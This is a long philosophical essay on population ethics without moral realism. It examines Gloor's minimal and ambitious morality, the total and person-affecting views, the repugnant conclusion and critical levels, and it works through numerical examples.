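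He compares having a child to making a promise, a parallel he also drew in his dissertation, *Making people happy, not making happy people* (2014). Someone who has promised to meet a friend has a reason to turn up, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. The conditional "if I make a promise, I keep it" matters as a whole. A person can satisfy it by keeping a promise or by never making one, and violates it only by making a promise and breaking it. The procreation asymmetry follows because "if I have a child, her life goes well" works the same way: people satisfy it by having a happy child or no child, and violate it by having a miserable one.

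Narveson's 1967 argument had the same logical form as Frick's. Frick adds an explanation of why our reasons to benefit people should have that form, and claims that this explanation also helps with the problem of choosing between different possible children. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, examine the principle behind the argument and find Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors.

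One of Gloor's readers pointed out that making and keeping a promise is no better than never having made it. If lives are like promises, the best we can say about a happy life is that nothing went wrong. Gloor replied that the analogy is about the responsibilities of creators. Good parents do what they owe their child, and they also make the world better for her now that she exists.

Another reader doubted that Frick's point makes any difference to decisions. A walker doesn't care about the number on her pedometer for its own sake, but she can still use it to see how far she has walked. Similarly, a defender of the total view could use the sum of welfare as a record of how people fare, and care only about the people. This seems right, and it limits what Frick's reversal can establish. Someone can think that people matter for their own sake and still want there to be more of them. *Against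 Conditional Beneficence*, a critique of Frick's paper, makes the related charge that he conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern the people in them.

In *Genethics*, Heyd (1992) questions whether ethics covers the creation of people at all. Moving out of a house containing asbestos to protect one's future children is an ordinary moral matter, because we assume the children will exist. Deciding whether to have another child is what he calls a genesis problem, a decision about whether people will exist, how many, and of what kind. The purest example is the biblical creation, when no human beings exist yet. God calls the finished world "very good", and Heyd asks whom it is good for.

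Heyd thinks that nothing can have value unless there are valuers, beings for whom things can be good or bad. It follows that creating Adam was good only for God. It was not good for Adam, who did not exist when God was deciding, or good independently of any point of view. Human parents' reasons for having children similarly come from their own wishes and projects, and they owe it to nobody to continue the human race. Heyd admits that few people accept a view this radical and that he has no conclusive argument for it. He also expects it to change behaviour very little, because people have a strong urge to have children and, since generations overlap, parents' own welfare depends on how their children fare.

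Neither argument supports anti-realism, since a realist could accept either conclusion as an objective fact. Gloor takes an alternative to intrinsic value from Frick, and he takes from Heyd the idea that judgments about creating people must be made from somebody's point of view. He doesn't fully follow either of them. He leaves room for people who want to create more happy lives, and he also wants possible people to be considered.

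### When the goals are not given

If everyone affected by a choice already exists, their interests and goals are a fairly clear guide. A hospital choosing a treatment can ask its patients what they want. Someone who merely wants to be decent won't treat them against their will, while someone who wants to do the most good will help them get what they want. The second person is something like a preference utilitarian, who tries to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Some cases are still hard, because people's goals can be vague or changeable.

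A choice that creates people determines how many beings with goals there will be and what goals they will have. Gloor thinks philosophers pay too little attention to the goals. Possible people don't all share one psychology. One happy person may be glad every day that she was born, while a Buddhist monk who is just as happy may think it would have been no loss if he had never existed. If creating happy people is good because they will be grateful for it, then creating the first person has great value and creating the monk has none, which Gloor finds arbitrary. We can't find out what would be good for new people until we have decided which new people to consider.

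Two standpoints remain. The first is that of people who exist or are sure to exist. Gloor imagines settlers with advanced technology deciding what to do with a huge unused garden. For most of them, this is more a question of meaning and purpose than of morality, and how much the distant future matters depends partly on how much they care about it. The second standpoint is that of possible people. We can't consult them, so Gloor suggests imagining that they exist and asking how they compare their lives with never having been born. He grants that this procedure is very subjective and says that is partly his point.

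A realist wants a third standpoint, from which one future is simply better than another. Gloor follows Heyd in denying that there is one. A reader objected that we can compare futures without a mysterious property of goodness, by asking which one we have reason to prefer. If one future contains happy people who don't exist in the other, that seems like an intelligible reason for a kind person to prefer it.

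Gloor answered that "preferable" raises the same difficulty as "good" if it is meant as a basic concept that can't be explained further. He would accept a definition on which one future is preferable if well-informed, philosophically skilled people who think carefully about morality would come to agree that it is, but he doubts that they would agree about population ethics. This is probably the main disagreement between Gloor and his critics. Someone who thinks that a happy life gives all kind people a reason to create it, whether or not they care about creating lives, won't accept that only two standpoints exist. But if someone thinks that reasons depend on what a person cares about, they will find it natural that a totalist has this reason and her neighbour doesn't.

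### Minimal and ambitious morality

Gloor divides morality into two parts. One is minimal morality, the undemanding duty to respect other people's interests and goals, or, as he puts it, "don't be a jerk". It resembles a fair agreement between people with different aims, except that it also protects animals and future generations, who can't reciprocate. It mostly forbids harm but includes some duties to help when helping is easy. Gloor thinks, for instance, that it requires us to rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond.

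Ambitious morality is the optional project of doing the most moral or altruistic thing. Few people organise their lives around it, and minimal morality allows everyone else to pursue whatever else they care about. Gloor thinks minimal and ambitious morality mostly recommend the same actions where people's interests and goals are settled. When goals are open, minimal morality instead allows several options, and an altruist who wants to know which is best needs something more specific.

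Gloor wants minimal morality to be fair to people with different ambitious moralities, so it can't depend on any one of them. If it were just a less demanding version of an ambitious morality, each ambitious morality would have its own minimum. A totalist and someone with a suffering-focused view would then disagree about what they owed each other, and neither would have any special reason to accept the other's rules. On Gloor's account, an ambitious morality guides the choices that minimal morality leaves open, but never overrides it.

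Gloor compares this to party politics. A Democrat may think Republicans are wrong about nearly everything, but she doesn't poison her Republican neighbour's tea on election day, because she also cares about democracy. Gloor has some sympathy for suffering-focused ethics, and says that if he thought it was the one true morality, he might think it acceptable to destroy the world. Instead, he uses his convictions to "cast a vote" for the future he wants, and would not impose it on people who want something else.

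This also explains why someone free to choose among the three projects in the earlier budget example would not be equally free to push the 50 people at −20 down to −40. Those 50 people exist and want their lives to go better, so minimal morality protects them. Gloor justifies this protection by appealing to the sense of fairness that most people already have, without claiming that the protection rests on a moral fact. This leaves open what to say to someone who lacks that sense.

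Gloor uses a comparison with athletic fitness to argue that ambitious morality has more than one good interpretation. Suppose someone dreams of being as fit as possible. Sprinters and marathon runners are both fit, but they train differently, and a person who exercises to protect her heart might avoid both regimes. Further study of the word "fitness" won't show which of them is the fittest. Someone with this dream can pick whichever kind of fitness appeals to her most, or stay undecided, but she can't call a person fit who gets out of breath on the stairs. Gloor thinks the same is true of "the most altruistic thing". The phrase rules out a great deal, but it doesn't determine whether to create happy people.

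In an imagined dialogue, Gloor considers why an anti-realist would form a view on population ethics if she knows that equally thoughtful people will form others. Gloor answers that her motivation never came from the concept of morality, but from something concrete, such as the thought of the drowning child. As she learns about population ethics, she may find that one answer motivates her in the same way. Other people's disagreement would worry her only if it suggested that she had made a mistake, so it needn't weaken her conviction if there is no fact to be mistaken about.

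The fitness comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it, because a realist will say that "altruism" isn't like "fitness". Gloor isn't certain of the claim, but he assumes by default that "altruism" has several equally defensible interpretations, and thinks a single moral truth would be a surprising discovery. He knows of no uncontroversial way to extend a concern for interests and goals to cases where these aren't yet fixed. A brilliant future argument might persuade everyone to accept one population ethics, but we could still wonder whether its author was just good at rhetoric.

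### Complaints and appeals

To work out what creators owe to possible people, Gloor imagines a court hearing in which the possible people bring complaints or appeals to their creators. A complaint is something a fair-minded creator can't defensibly ignore, even if she has no particular wish to help. An appeal is a request to someone who already wants to benefit the people she creates. Minimal morality requires creators to avoid complaints, and an ambitious morality that includes possible people tries to grant appeals.

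Gloor illustrates these complaints with three rules for creators. They should not make minds that regret being born, or put new minds in mediocre circumstances when they could easily have provided better ones. They also should not make minds destined for constant misery, even if they give those minds a strong desire to go on existing. Under the last rule, a creator can't justify engineering willing slaves by saying that the slaves don't object.

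Courts have heard complaints of roughly this kind. Heyd describes an Israeli woman who asked a doctor whether she might pass on a serious genetic disease that ran in her family, intending not to conceive if there was a danger. The doctor, allegedly through negligence, told her there was no cause for concern, and she had a son with the disease, who faced a short life of very low quality. The parents sued for themselves and for the boy, and a majority of Israel's Supreme Court allowed the boy's claim to go ahead. Heyd finds such claims deeply puzzling because the boy's only alternative was never to exist. Gloor considers a child who wishes he had never been born the clearest case of someone with a complaint.

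Happy people whom nobody creates have no matching complaint, because a couple who remain childless don't single out anyone to exclude. But if the couple have a child who regrets being born, they have singled her out, and they can't answer her complaint by saying that someone else might have liked her life. So minimal morality contains a weak version of the procreation asymmetry, which applies even to people whose ambitious morality has no such asymmetry.

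Appeals from possible people are harder to deal with because they conflict. Gloor imagines one possible person who asks for the best chance of a good life and accepts some risk of a bad one. Another asks above all not to have a bad life, and would not be grateful for a good one.

Suppose both are possible settlers in the budget example. Neither knows which life would be theirs, so each has a 99% chance of +20 and a 1% chance of −40. The first counts the possible gain and the possible loss, and expects an average gain of 19.4 points, while the second counts only the possible loss and expects an average loss of 0.4. Multiplied by 10,000 settlers, these figures equal Settle's totals under the total view (+194,000) and the suffering-focused view (−4,000). The possible settlers therefore disagree in the same way as the two views, and the creator has to decide whom to listen to.

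The three main views become different ways of specifying ambitious morality. Gloor calls the suffering-focused view "subjectivist anti-natalism". Anti-natalism is the view that it is bad to bring people into existence.

| Ambitious morality | Sure-to-exist people | Possible people |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | count equally with possible people | grant the appeals of those who would be glad of a happy life |
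| Person-affecting view | receive nearly all of the altruist's effort | avoid complaints, but don't try to do what is best for them |
| Suffering-focused view | count equally with possible people | grant the appeals of those who don't mind non-existence but want to avoid a bad life |

Gloor thinks an altruist has to choose between putting people who are sure to exist first and including possible people. Even if she counts everyone equally, there could be so many possible people that their appeals dominate her decisions. She still has to treat her contemporaries decently, even if much more seems to be at stake in the future.

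This makes Gloor's versions of the three views milder than the rankings they are based on. For example, the total view ranks 2,000 people at welfare level 50 above 1,000 people at 80. If the first thousand are already alive, moving to the larger population would lower each one's welfare by 30 points, and minimal morality forbids the change unless enough of them agree to it. If the choice is instead between two ways to populate an empty, distant galaxy, minimal morality allows either, so a totalist can choose the larger population and others can choose the smaller.

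The same distinction matters to someone who gives suffering absolute priority. Critics say she would have to destroy a paradise to spare one inhabitant a pinprick. Gloor replies that she must not destroy it, because the inhabitants want to live. If she could instead create the paradise, pinprick included, by pressing a button, he thinks she probably should, because many existing people would strongly want her to and it would be petty to refuse them over a pinprick.

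Gloor's list of complaints is less strict than it looks, because the complaints don't count against a creator who acted on a defensible idea of what is best for possible people. A totalist who creates a vast number of slightly happy people, when she could have created a few very happy ones, has such a defence, but a company that did the same for cheap labour would not. So whether a creator has wronged the people she creates can depend on why she created them, which will seem odd to anyone who thinks their complaint is about the lives they got.

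### Why treat population ethics like other life goals?

Gloor's most direct argument for the freedom to choose is a comparison with the wish to live forever. If one person badly wants to live forever and another doesn't, and both know the arguments on each side, few of us would insist that one of them must be wrong. Yet many of us do assume this when two people disagree about population ethics. Gloor sees a tension here and suggests resolving it by treating population ethics as we treat the wish to live forever.

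Gloor's essay *The Life-Goals Framework* defines a life goal as something a person wants for its own sake and pursues with an "optimizing mindset". The person looks for better ways to achieve the goal, cares about it in every part of life, and tries to stay committed to it. Suppose a doctor works hard to save lives at the hospital but never considers whether she could save more by changing jobs or giving to charity. She has what Gloor calls a life plan. If she reorganised her career and spending around saving lives, she would have a life goal.

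Life goals need not be moral or even aim at a measurable result. Gloor's Achilles wants to be the bravest warrior, so he jumps into battles he would avoid if he were calculating his chances of lasting fame. Someone who doesn't yet know what she values can also adopt an indirect goal, such as acting on whatever she would conclude after long reflection. Gloor warns that reflection may not lead to a single answer, in which case small differences in her starting point could change her conclusion.

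He thinks people arrive at life goals much as they decide between a skiing trip and a weekend at home. They picture each option, notice that they want both comfort and an active life, and keep redescribing the choice until one option feels like their own. Since people differ in temperament and experience, it would be strange if they all ended up with the same goal.

This is plausible as psychology, but a realist can accept all of it. She will say that people also form beliefs about medicine in different ways, and some of those beliefs are false. The comparison with living forever is more persuasive, but she can answer it too. When we say that it's up to someone whether to seek a longer life, we may mean only that others shouldn't interfere, not that every answer is equally good. Also, my wish to live forever mostly affects me, whereas someone who acts on a population ethics may bring thousands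 of other people into existence. Gloor's protections for those people reduce this difference but don't remove it. So the argument is strongest for readers who already think that no fact settles how a person should live, because they would need a special reason to make an exception for population ethics.

### An axiology of one's own

The most useful objection in the comments came from Richard Ngo, who has written about ethics along similar lines and agreed with much of the essay. He thought Gloor was mixing up two ways values can be subjective. Ngo's values might be subjective in that they are just his own and he doesn't claim they are correct for everyone, but that doesn't mean they depend on the wishes of the people he wants to help. For example, he could be a hedonist, who thinks pleasant experiences make a life go well whatever the person living it wants, and still admit that hedonism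 is only his own outlook.

Gloor agreed. He explained that he had been simplifying when he said that ambitious morality amounts to something like preference utilitarianism for a fixed population. He meant that different ambitious moralities overlap a lot in practice when people's goals are settled. He also accepted that a person can have her own axiology, and that "Population ethics without an objective axiology" would have been a more accurate title. He had used a similar title in a draft but shortened it to make it catchier. Ngo replied that omitting "objective" makes a big difference, since he thinks all axiologies are subjective.

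It also affects how we should read Gloor's starting point, that "value depends on someone's interests or goals". That "someone" could be the person doing the valuing or the people who benefit. Anti-realism supports only the first reading. The idea that altruists should give people what they want is a popular moral outlook, but an anti-realist need not accept it. Gloor acknowledges that he has chosen to emphasise interests and goals.

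A hedonist might want to connect an unwilling man to an experience machine, which would give him a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Gloor calls this a preposterous idea of care. But if there are no moral facts, the hedonist isn't making a factual mistake about what altruism is. Minimal morality is what rules out her plan. Gloor's claim that the choice is open only where people's goals are open therefore depends on everyone accepting minimal morality, including those whose idea of helping conflicts with it.

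### What minimal morality leaves vague

That relies heavily on a rule whose limits Gloor admits he hasn't worked out. "Don't be a jerk" clearly forbids killing people to spare them future pain and clearly doesn't require anyone to give away most of her income, but many decisions between these are less clear. He thinks this is tolerable because many moral ideas have unclear boundaries. He also says he could explain more clearly what justifies minimal morality, and that he hasn't said exactly which facts about a person's interests and goals give a thing its conditional value.

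He also has no settled answer to Parfit's Identity Problem, which philosophers now call the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple can have a child in poor health now, at +20, or wait and have a different, healthier child at +60. Most people think they should wait, but if they don't, the first child has nothing to complain about.

Gloor suggests treating the two possible children as a group. If neither knew which of them would be born, both would want their parents to choose the child with the better life, so parents who ignore this show too little concern for possible people in general. One reader doubted that this avoids the need for an axiology. A group has no interests beyond those of its members, so calling one outcome better for the group looks like ranking the outcomes.

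Gloor granted some tension and narrowed the proposal. Possible people have different psychologies, so they would agree on a demand only if ignoring it were worse on practically every defensible view. Minimal morality would forbid only choices that are worse in this way.

On the simple formulas used earlier, the couple who refuse to wait would pass this test. The total view counts their choice as 40 points worse than waiting, but the other two views count it as no better or worse, since both children are merely possible and both would have lives above zero. A finer suffering-focused view, which also counted the bad periods within good lives, would probably favour waiting. The person-affecting view would need an extra rule for choosing between possible people, and Gloor cites work on such rules by Teruji Thomas and Christopher Meacham. He doubts that any solution would change what altruists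 do in practice, but he allows that the difficulty may reflect a deeper problem with his framework.

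## Choosing the total view

Someone who adopts the total view as an aim wants the sum of welfare to be as large as possible, but doesn't claim that everyone else has to want this. She counts possible people as much as existing people and regards a happy life as a benefit to whoever gets it.

In the budget example, she chooses Settle. The project creates 10,000 settlers with an average welfare of 19.4, and 1,470 at that average would be enough to outweigh everything Enrich does for 950 existing people. Her choice leaves 50 people at −20 whom she could have helped, and it creates 100 people at −40. She may hate this, but she thinks the happy settlers' lives make up for it.

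The totalist in Gloor's *Population ethics without axiology* has a slightly narrower aim, because he favours possible people who would be glad of a happy life. That excludes the happy monk who doesn't mind whether he was born, although the formula counts his welfare in full. So a chooser has to decide whether she cares about happiness itself or about people being glad to be alive. The difference is small here, because if a tenth of the happy settlers were like the monk, Settle would lose 19,800 points and still be far ahead.

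### Gratitude for being alive

An anti-realist can't support the total view by proving it correct. Smart's appeal to general benevolence in Smart and Williams isn't enough either, because a benevolent person might want everyone who exists to be happy without wanting more people to exist. To get from benevolence to the total view, she has to see creating someone as a way of being kind to them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Against Neutrality about Creating Happy Lives*, tries to get readers to see it that way. He starts with how precious his own life seems to him, down to a curb where he used to sit with friends after school. He then imagines a man, Wilbur, whose machine creates people and lets him inspect their lives in advance. Wilbur can spend a few unpleasant hours creating Carlsmith or take a lovely walk to a café. Wilbur looks through Carlsmith's whole life, including the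 pains and the boredom, and gives up the walk. Carlsmith says he would thank Wilbur as he would someone who had saved his life, and would pay him if Wilbur accepted money.

Carlsmith imagines standing at the machine himself. He can create Michael, who would fall in love, have children, take pride in his work and die of cancer, weeping with gratitude for all of it. Carlsmith would want others to give him the chance to live, so he thinks he should do the same for Michael. He compares the choice to inviting a guest to a party they would be deeply glad to have attended, rather than treating Michael as a container for extra goodness.

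Carlsmith sees two possible replies to Narveson's objection that nobody benefits from being created. Existing might be good for a person without being better for them than not existing, as McMahan has suggested, or it might in fact be better for them. Carlsmith doesn't commit to either reply, and he doesn't think the objection is a strong reason to stop being grateful for being created.

For an anti-realist, this is a reason only if she responds to it. The monk would not have asked Wilbur to give up his walk, so the same golden rule leaves him indifferent about creating Michael. Carlsmith wonders whether people who feel neutral about creating happy lives tend to be lukewarm about life in general. He admits he has little evidence for this, and he warns against projecting one's own mood onto other people's lives, a warning that also applies to people who are enthusiastic about life.

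The response may also be unstable. One commenter found the essay convincing but said they changed position every time they read something about population ethics. Smart thought there might be no ethical system that appeals even "to the same person in different moods", which would be a problem for anyone who wants to organise their life around one.

Sharing Carlsmith's feelings does not commit a reader to the total view. Michael's life is wonderful, but the total view also values lives that are barely worth living. Carlsmith claims to have a reason to create Michael, but no duty, and he leaves open how to weigh that reason against others. He also allows that we may feel a stronger pull to help people who already exist, while a totalist has to value a unit of welfare equally wherever it occurs.

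Someone could reject neutrality and still give a new person's welfare only half the weight of an existing person's. Settle would then score 97,000 points and Enrich 28,500, and Enrich would score higher only if the weight fell below about 15%. So someone who isn't a totalist could often make the same choices as one.

Gloor gives similar advice to people who want to persuade others of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He thinks they should acknowledge that there may be no objective answer, and explain what sort of future they are fighting for and why.

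### Accepting the repugnant conclusion without a truth to follow

A realist who finds the repugnant conclusion horrible can accept it anyway, because the moral truth might be horrible. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith describes realist friends who do this. Most of them are total utilitarians, and in his version of the conclusion they have to prefer a vast number of slightly happy lizards to Utopia. They tell him they would obviously choose Utopia if they were free to do what they wanted.

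An anti-realist is free in this sense, so something other than truth would have to persuade her to choose the total view. She may like the principles behind the mere addition argument. If she holds them as attitudes, they can still conflict with her attachment to Utopia, just as "Boo to snakes", in Smart's example, conflicts with "Hurrah for reptiles". But the conflict alone doesn't determine which attitude she should give up.

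The blogger Scott Alexander chose to keep Utopia. In a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he wrote that if his principles had a terrible implication, he would switch to others. If every set of principles had terrible implications in extreme cases, he would stop applying principles to those cases and keep his world of five billion extremely happy people. He later added that he would rather leave this part of population ethics vague until someone finds rules that violate his intuitions less blatantly. Carlsmith doubts that Alexander has faced the full difficulty, but agrees that an anti-realist who doesn't want the lizards never has to choose them.

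Some people dislike conflicts among their values and want to resolve them. Carlsmith doesn't think this preference explains enough, because it makes consistency one value among many, and a person could care about it less than Utopia. Zhao argues more generally in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural justification for building simple, consistent moral theories assumes realism, and that if realism is false there may be no justification at all.

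She still has the concern that led her to the total view. If she pictures a life at +1 and is glad for the person living it, she may not want that gladness to count for less when there are a trillion such people. She can accept the repugnant conclusion for the sake of the people in the larger population, even if she finds Utopia more attractive to look at.

If she accepts the conclusion only because her formula implies it, she has probably picked the wrong formula. Her distaste doesn't have to make her reject the conclusion, since most aims have some unwelcome consequences. A person who values honesty, for example, will sometimes have to say things she would rather not. But as an anti-realist, she can't dismiss her distaste as easily as a realist, who can say that it is irrelevant to what is true. Her distaste is evidence about what she wants, which is what she is basing her choice on.

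### Twenty-nine authors on the repugnant conclusion

Before she relies on this distaste, she should check that it doesn't rest on a mistake. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), a joint statement by 29 researchers, lists several ways it could. People can't intuitively grasp very large numbers, and they are bad at adding up many small amounts. They may imagine themselves as members of each population and favour the one where they would live best. They may also picture a life barely worth living as a bad life.

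A realist can treat all of these as reasons to distrust her intuition as evidence, but they affect a chooser differently. If the chooser was picturing miserable lives, she rejected a different future from the one described and should reconsider. If she was imagining where she would rather live, she may not want that preference to influence an altruistic aim. But if a trillion people move her no more than a billion do, she has made a mistake only if she wants her concern to grow with the number of people.

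The signatories agree that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it entails the repugnant conclusion, and that its other properties matter and may be decisive. They don't say whether the conclusion is true or whether avoiding it would be desirable. They also quote Parfit's late view that we can't justifiably reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

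A totalist can use the statement to answer anyone who thinks this one implication disqualifies her aim, but it isn't a reason to adopt that aim. Parfit's advice also has less force for someone who isn't looking for a true theory, because she isn't ignoring evidence when she refuses a future she doesn't want.

Some of the signatories add that the total view may never recommend anything repugnant in practice, since the enormous population in the Repugnant Conclusion may never be possible. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?* that climate change will plausibly reduce both average welfare and the number of future people, so the total and average views probably both recommend cutting emissions as fast as is politically feasible. If most decisions are like this, a totalist may never have to act on the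 Repugnant Conclusion.

### A crowded paradise and an empty galaxy

If the choice did come up, much would depend on whether people already existed. Under Gloor's minimal morality, a totalist may choose the larger, worse-off population for an empty galaxy, but she may not impose it on people already living in a paradise.

This restriction also affects the mere addition argument. A totalist may take the first step, from A to A+, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. The second step, from A+ to B, takes 31 points from each of the original thousand. Gloor's rule would require her to get enough of them to agree, so she may have to stop at A+ even if she thinks B is the best of the three populations.

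The rule protects the people now living in the paradise, though, and in 150 years they will all be dead. Who replaces them depends on decisions made in the meantime. A totalist could plan for a huge, poor population to succeed them without lowering the welfare of anyone alive today. The main obstacle is that the inhabitants probably care about what becomes of their descendants and their home, and minimal morality requires respecting people's goals as well as their comfort. Gloor hasn't said how far a wish about the distant future can restrict what others do.

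### Setting a critical level

A totalist who can't accept the repugnant conclusion could also adjust her aim by adopting a critical level, $c$, which she subtracts from the welfare of each new person:

$$V_c(X) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i(X) + \sum_{j \in X,\; j \notin S} \big(w_j(X) - c\big)$$

With $c = 0$ this is the total view. Settle creates 10,000 people, so it is worth 194,000 − 10,000$c$, while Enrich stays at 28,500 because it creates nobody. The two are equal when $c$ is 16.55.

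| Critical level | Value of Settle | Best project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194,000 | Settle |
| 10 | 94,000 | Settle |
| 16.55 | 28,500 | Settle and Enrich tie |
| 18 | 14,000 | Enrich |
| 20 | −6,000 | Enrich |

A positive critical level has a drawback called the sadistic conclusion, which Subramanian (2023) discusses in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics*. If $c$ is 10, adding 1,000 people at +5 subtracts 5,000 points, while adding ten people at −40 subtracts only 500. The chooser would have to prefer creating the ten miserable people to creating the thousand whose lives are worth living. In terms of Arrhenius's sixth theorem, she has given up Weak Non-Sadism to keep Weak Quality Addition.

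She also hasn't entirely escaped the repugnant conclusion. If $c$ is 10, a large enough population at +11 still outranks a smaller one at +80, although this is less disturbing than the same conclusion with lives at +1. Budolfson and Spears argue that no plausible theory avoids conclusions of this kind once we include people whom the choice doesn't affect. Even the average view leads to them. If a million people have already lived at level 0, adding a million at +1 raises the average to 0.5, but adding 1,000 at +80 raises it only to about 0.08.

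An anti-realist who accepts a critical-level theory chooses the value of $c$, which a realist would have to discover. One way to choose it is to imagine worse and worse lives and ask at what point she would no longer be glad to create one, leaving aside its effects on anyone else.

Her reasons for adopting the aim limit which critical level $c$ she can sensibly choose. If she was moved by gratitude, that is a reason to set $c$ near zero, because a person at +10 might also want to thank Wilbur, yet at a critical level of 16.55 creating that person counts as a loss of 6.55 points. Someone who mainly wants a flourishing civilisation can set $c$ much higher.

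A considered aim is unlikely to include a threshold as exact as 16.55. Nobody can picture the difference between a life at 16 and a life at 17 well enough to prefer creating only the second. The welfare forecasts are no more precise, and if the happy settlers were at +21 instead of +20, the threshold would move to 17.54. A chooser is more likely to have a rough range in mind. If her range is 5 to 12, Settle ranks first at every level in it, so she doesn't need an exact figure.

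If her range for $c$ runs from 14 to 18, it doesn't determine which project to choose. A realist with the same range can treat $c$ like any other uncertain fact. If she thinks 14 and 18 are equally likely, the expected value of Settle is 34,000, so she picks Settle. An anti-realist has no unknown value of $c$ to assign probabilities to, unless she wants to follow whatever she would conclude after further reflection. Otherwise she can leave the two projects unranked and choose on other grounds, such as what the existing people would prefer.

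She could also just pick a number. But if she picks 16 because she already prefers Settle, the number plays no part in her decision. It would guide her only if she kept to it in her next choice, when the settlers might be at +15.

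## Choosing to put existing people first

Someone who puts existing people first wants those who are here, or will be here whatever she does, to get as much as possible of what they want. In the budget example she chooses Enrich. She has nothing against the 9,900 happy settlers, but they aren't the people she has set out to help.

Gloor describes this aim as preference utilitarianism for existing and sure-to-exist people, combined with minimal morality for possible people. The altruism of someone with this aim can be as demanding as a totalist's, but it covers a smaller group.

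She may still end up creating many people, because existing people may want her to. Suppose the thousand existing people long to see the new place settled, and would each gain 35 points from it. Settle then gains 35,000 points for existing people, against 28,500 for Enrich. The person-affecting formula subtracts 4,000 for the miserable settlers, which leaves 31,000, still more than Enrich. Gloor's minimal morality may not subtract anything, since it treats possible misery as a limit on what she may do instead of weighing it against other people's gains. He says people may have as many children as they like if the children are happy in expectation, and a settler's expected welfare is 19.4.

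A philosopher who offers a person-affecting view as the true axiology implies that totalists are mistaken, and he needs a theory of how different futures compare. Someone who chooses to put existing people first is more like a doctor who spends her career treating patients in one town. The doctor needn't think that sick people elsewhere matter less, or have a view about which of two distant hospitals is better.

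Gloor thinks this weakens the standard objections to person-affecting views. Critics say these views give unacceptable answers about what is best for new people. In his view, the chooser has already decided whom to benefit and can leave the question of what is best for new people partly open.

### The neutrality argument

Broome describes the intuition of neutrality as the view that we should count a new person's effects on other people, but not the goodness of her own life. He argues against it using one possible person, whom we can call Nora. She might never exist, exist with a wellbeing of 20, or exist with a wellbeing of 60. If "neutral" means "equally good", then her existing at either level is exactly as good as her not existing, so Nora at 20 is as good as Nora at 60. But Nora at 60 is surely better, since she is 40 points better off and nobody is worse off.

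The review of *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two other meanings of "neutral" that Broome considers. The outcomes with and without Nora might be incommensurate, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Or it might be vague which is better. Both readings avoid the contradiction, but Broome argues that they are incompatible with each other. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the intuition is defensible if we interpret it correctly.

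Incommensurateness has an awkward consequence for anyone who cares most about existing people. Suppose that creating Nora with a wellbeing of 60 would lower the wellbeing of Omar, who already exists, by 10 points, while creating her at 20 wouldn't affect him. The first outcome is still better than the second, by 30 points. If Omar's loss made the first outcome worse than not creating Nora, then creating her at 20 would be worse still, which contradicts the claim that adding her at 20 is neutral. So we would have to say that creating Nora at 60 doesn't make things worse overall, even though it makes Omar worse off.

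Gloor's chooser has a simpler answer, because she never claimed the outcomes were equally good. She can agree that 60 is better for Nora than 20, and add that her altruism isn't about whether Nora exists. Gloor accepts that such views tend to violate transitivity or a related condition, and thinks this is fine for someone who isn't trying to do the most for new people.

This works as a reply to the demand for a complete ranking, but she still has to choose. Suppose she has these options:

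| Option | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Don't create Nora | does not exist | 50 |
| Create her cheaply | 20 | 51 |
| Create her with care | 60 | 49 |

If she compares two options at a time, her preferences form a cycle. She prefers creating Nora cheaply to not creating her, because Omar gains a point, and not creating Nora to creating her with care, because Omar would lose a point. But she prefers creating Nora with care to creating her cheaply, because Nora exists either way and gains 40 points, while Omar loses only 2.

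Minimal morality breaks the circle when all three options are available. It rules out creating Nora at 20, because she could complain that the chooser could easily have created her at 60. Omar does better if Nora doesn't exist than if she is created at 60, so the chooser doesn't create her. If creating her at 60 were impossible, Nora would have no complaint about being at 20, and the chooser would create her at that level.

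Her choice therefore depends on an option she turns down, which looks irrational. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley compares this kind of pattern to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, Morgenbesser orders apple. When the waiter comes back to say that there is also cherry, Morgenbesser switches to blueberry.

The pattern makes more sense for complaints than for pies. A guest who is served stale bread has no complaint if his host has nothing else, but he does if the host also has a fresh loaf. This is so even though he would have had no complaint if the host had never invited him.

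### One child or another

Gloor's reply works less well when every option creates somebody. In one of Parfit's examples of the non-identity problem, a 14-year-old girl can have a child now or wait until she is 21 and have a different child. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* assigns levels of well-being to the case. The mother is at +10 either way, while her child will be at +5 if she has one now and at +10 if she waits. As with the couple who could wait for a healthier child, most people think she should wait, although neither choice makes anyone worse off.

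Thornley widens the gap with a choice between creating Amy at 1 and creating Bobby at 100. If existing people do equally well either way, ranking possible people second doesn't settle the choice. The chooser still has to ask what is best for possible people.

She could say that either choice is fine and toss a coin. Thornley calls views with this verdict "narrow" and notes that a growing number of philosophers accept it. On a "wide" view, she has to create Bobby. The difference between the views matters even more if existing people have something at stake. If having Amy is slightly more convenient for the mother, by one point, a narrow chooser creates Amy regardless of the 99-point difference between the children. Gloor has no settled answer to the problem and leaves the choice between the two versions open.

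An anti-realist can add a preference for the happier child whenever she is going to create a child anyway. She can hold this preference without saying whose sake it is for, but she must specify when it applies, which is difficult.

Thornley argues against narrow views by adding an option:

1. Create Amy at 1.
2. Create Bobby at 100.
3. Create both, each at 10.

If the first option is still permissible, the chooser may leave Amy at 1 even though just adding another person with a good life would have raised Amy to 10. If the third is permissible, the chooser may lower Bobby from 100 to 10 so that Amy can have a mediocre life. Even the total view forbids that, because total welfare falls from 100 to 20. If only the second is permissible, the availability of the third option has made it wrong to create Amy at 1, even though the third option is itself impermissible.

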